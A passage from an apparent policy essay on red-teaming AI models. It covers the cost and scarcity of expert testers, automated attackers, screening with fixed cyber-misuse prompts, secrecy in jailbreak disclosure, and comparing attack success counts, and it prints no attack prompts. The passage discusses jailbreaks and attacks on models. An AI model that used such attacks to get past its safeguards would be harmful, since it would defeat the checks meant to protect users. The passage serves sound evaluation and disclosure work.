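In the invented example, specialists accounted for 96% of the cost and found the only problem serious enough to delay the release. But most adaptive tests of a minor update would probably find little that the previous test had missed, so it matters which changes trigger one. A new permission deserves a test even if the model is unchanged, while a small gain in fluency may not.

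Money doesn't solve the shortage of testers, since several developers may want the same few people in the same month. Automated attackers can take over part of the work. For hacking, Oathout and colleagues sensibly suggest testing the model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, then having human experts judge whether what it built is dangerous. Developers can also use fixed prompts beforehand to help decide which models most need expert testing. On Scale AI's 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model gave a violating reply 44% of the time, while every closed leading model stayed below 16% and the best two below 1%. The open model's result already shows that it would help an attacker, so experts are more useful testing the two models that almost never failed.

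Secrecy is a more serious problem, because it limits who can check a result. Publishing a working attack lets strangers use it, but if a developer publishes only a success rate, readers have to take that number on trust. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that its members share collections of jailbreaks with one another. This helps those firms but not independent researchers. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, outsiders have few ways to report a jailbreak and may have to accept non-disclosure terms. One of its authors worked on research that found such jailbreaks, and so has both a stake in the issue and experience of it. Goel and colleagues describe a reasonable compromise of publishing results for each family of attacks, keeping the individual prompts private, and perhaps giving selected researchers controlled access.

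Results are also harder to compare, because they depend on who attacks. The office-assistant company had the same people attack both versions in the same week, so the difference between 4 and 15 successful attacks is meaningful. But this doubled the work, and neither number could be compared with a rival's result from a different team of attackers.

A small company that cannot afford any of this can still limit what a successful attack would achieve, for example by leaving the calendar tool switched off or requiring approval for every invitation until it can pay for a test.
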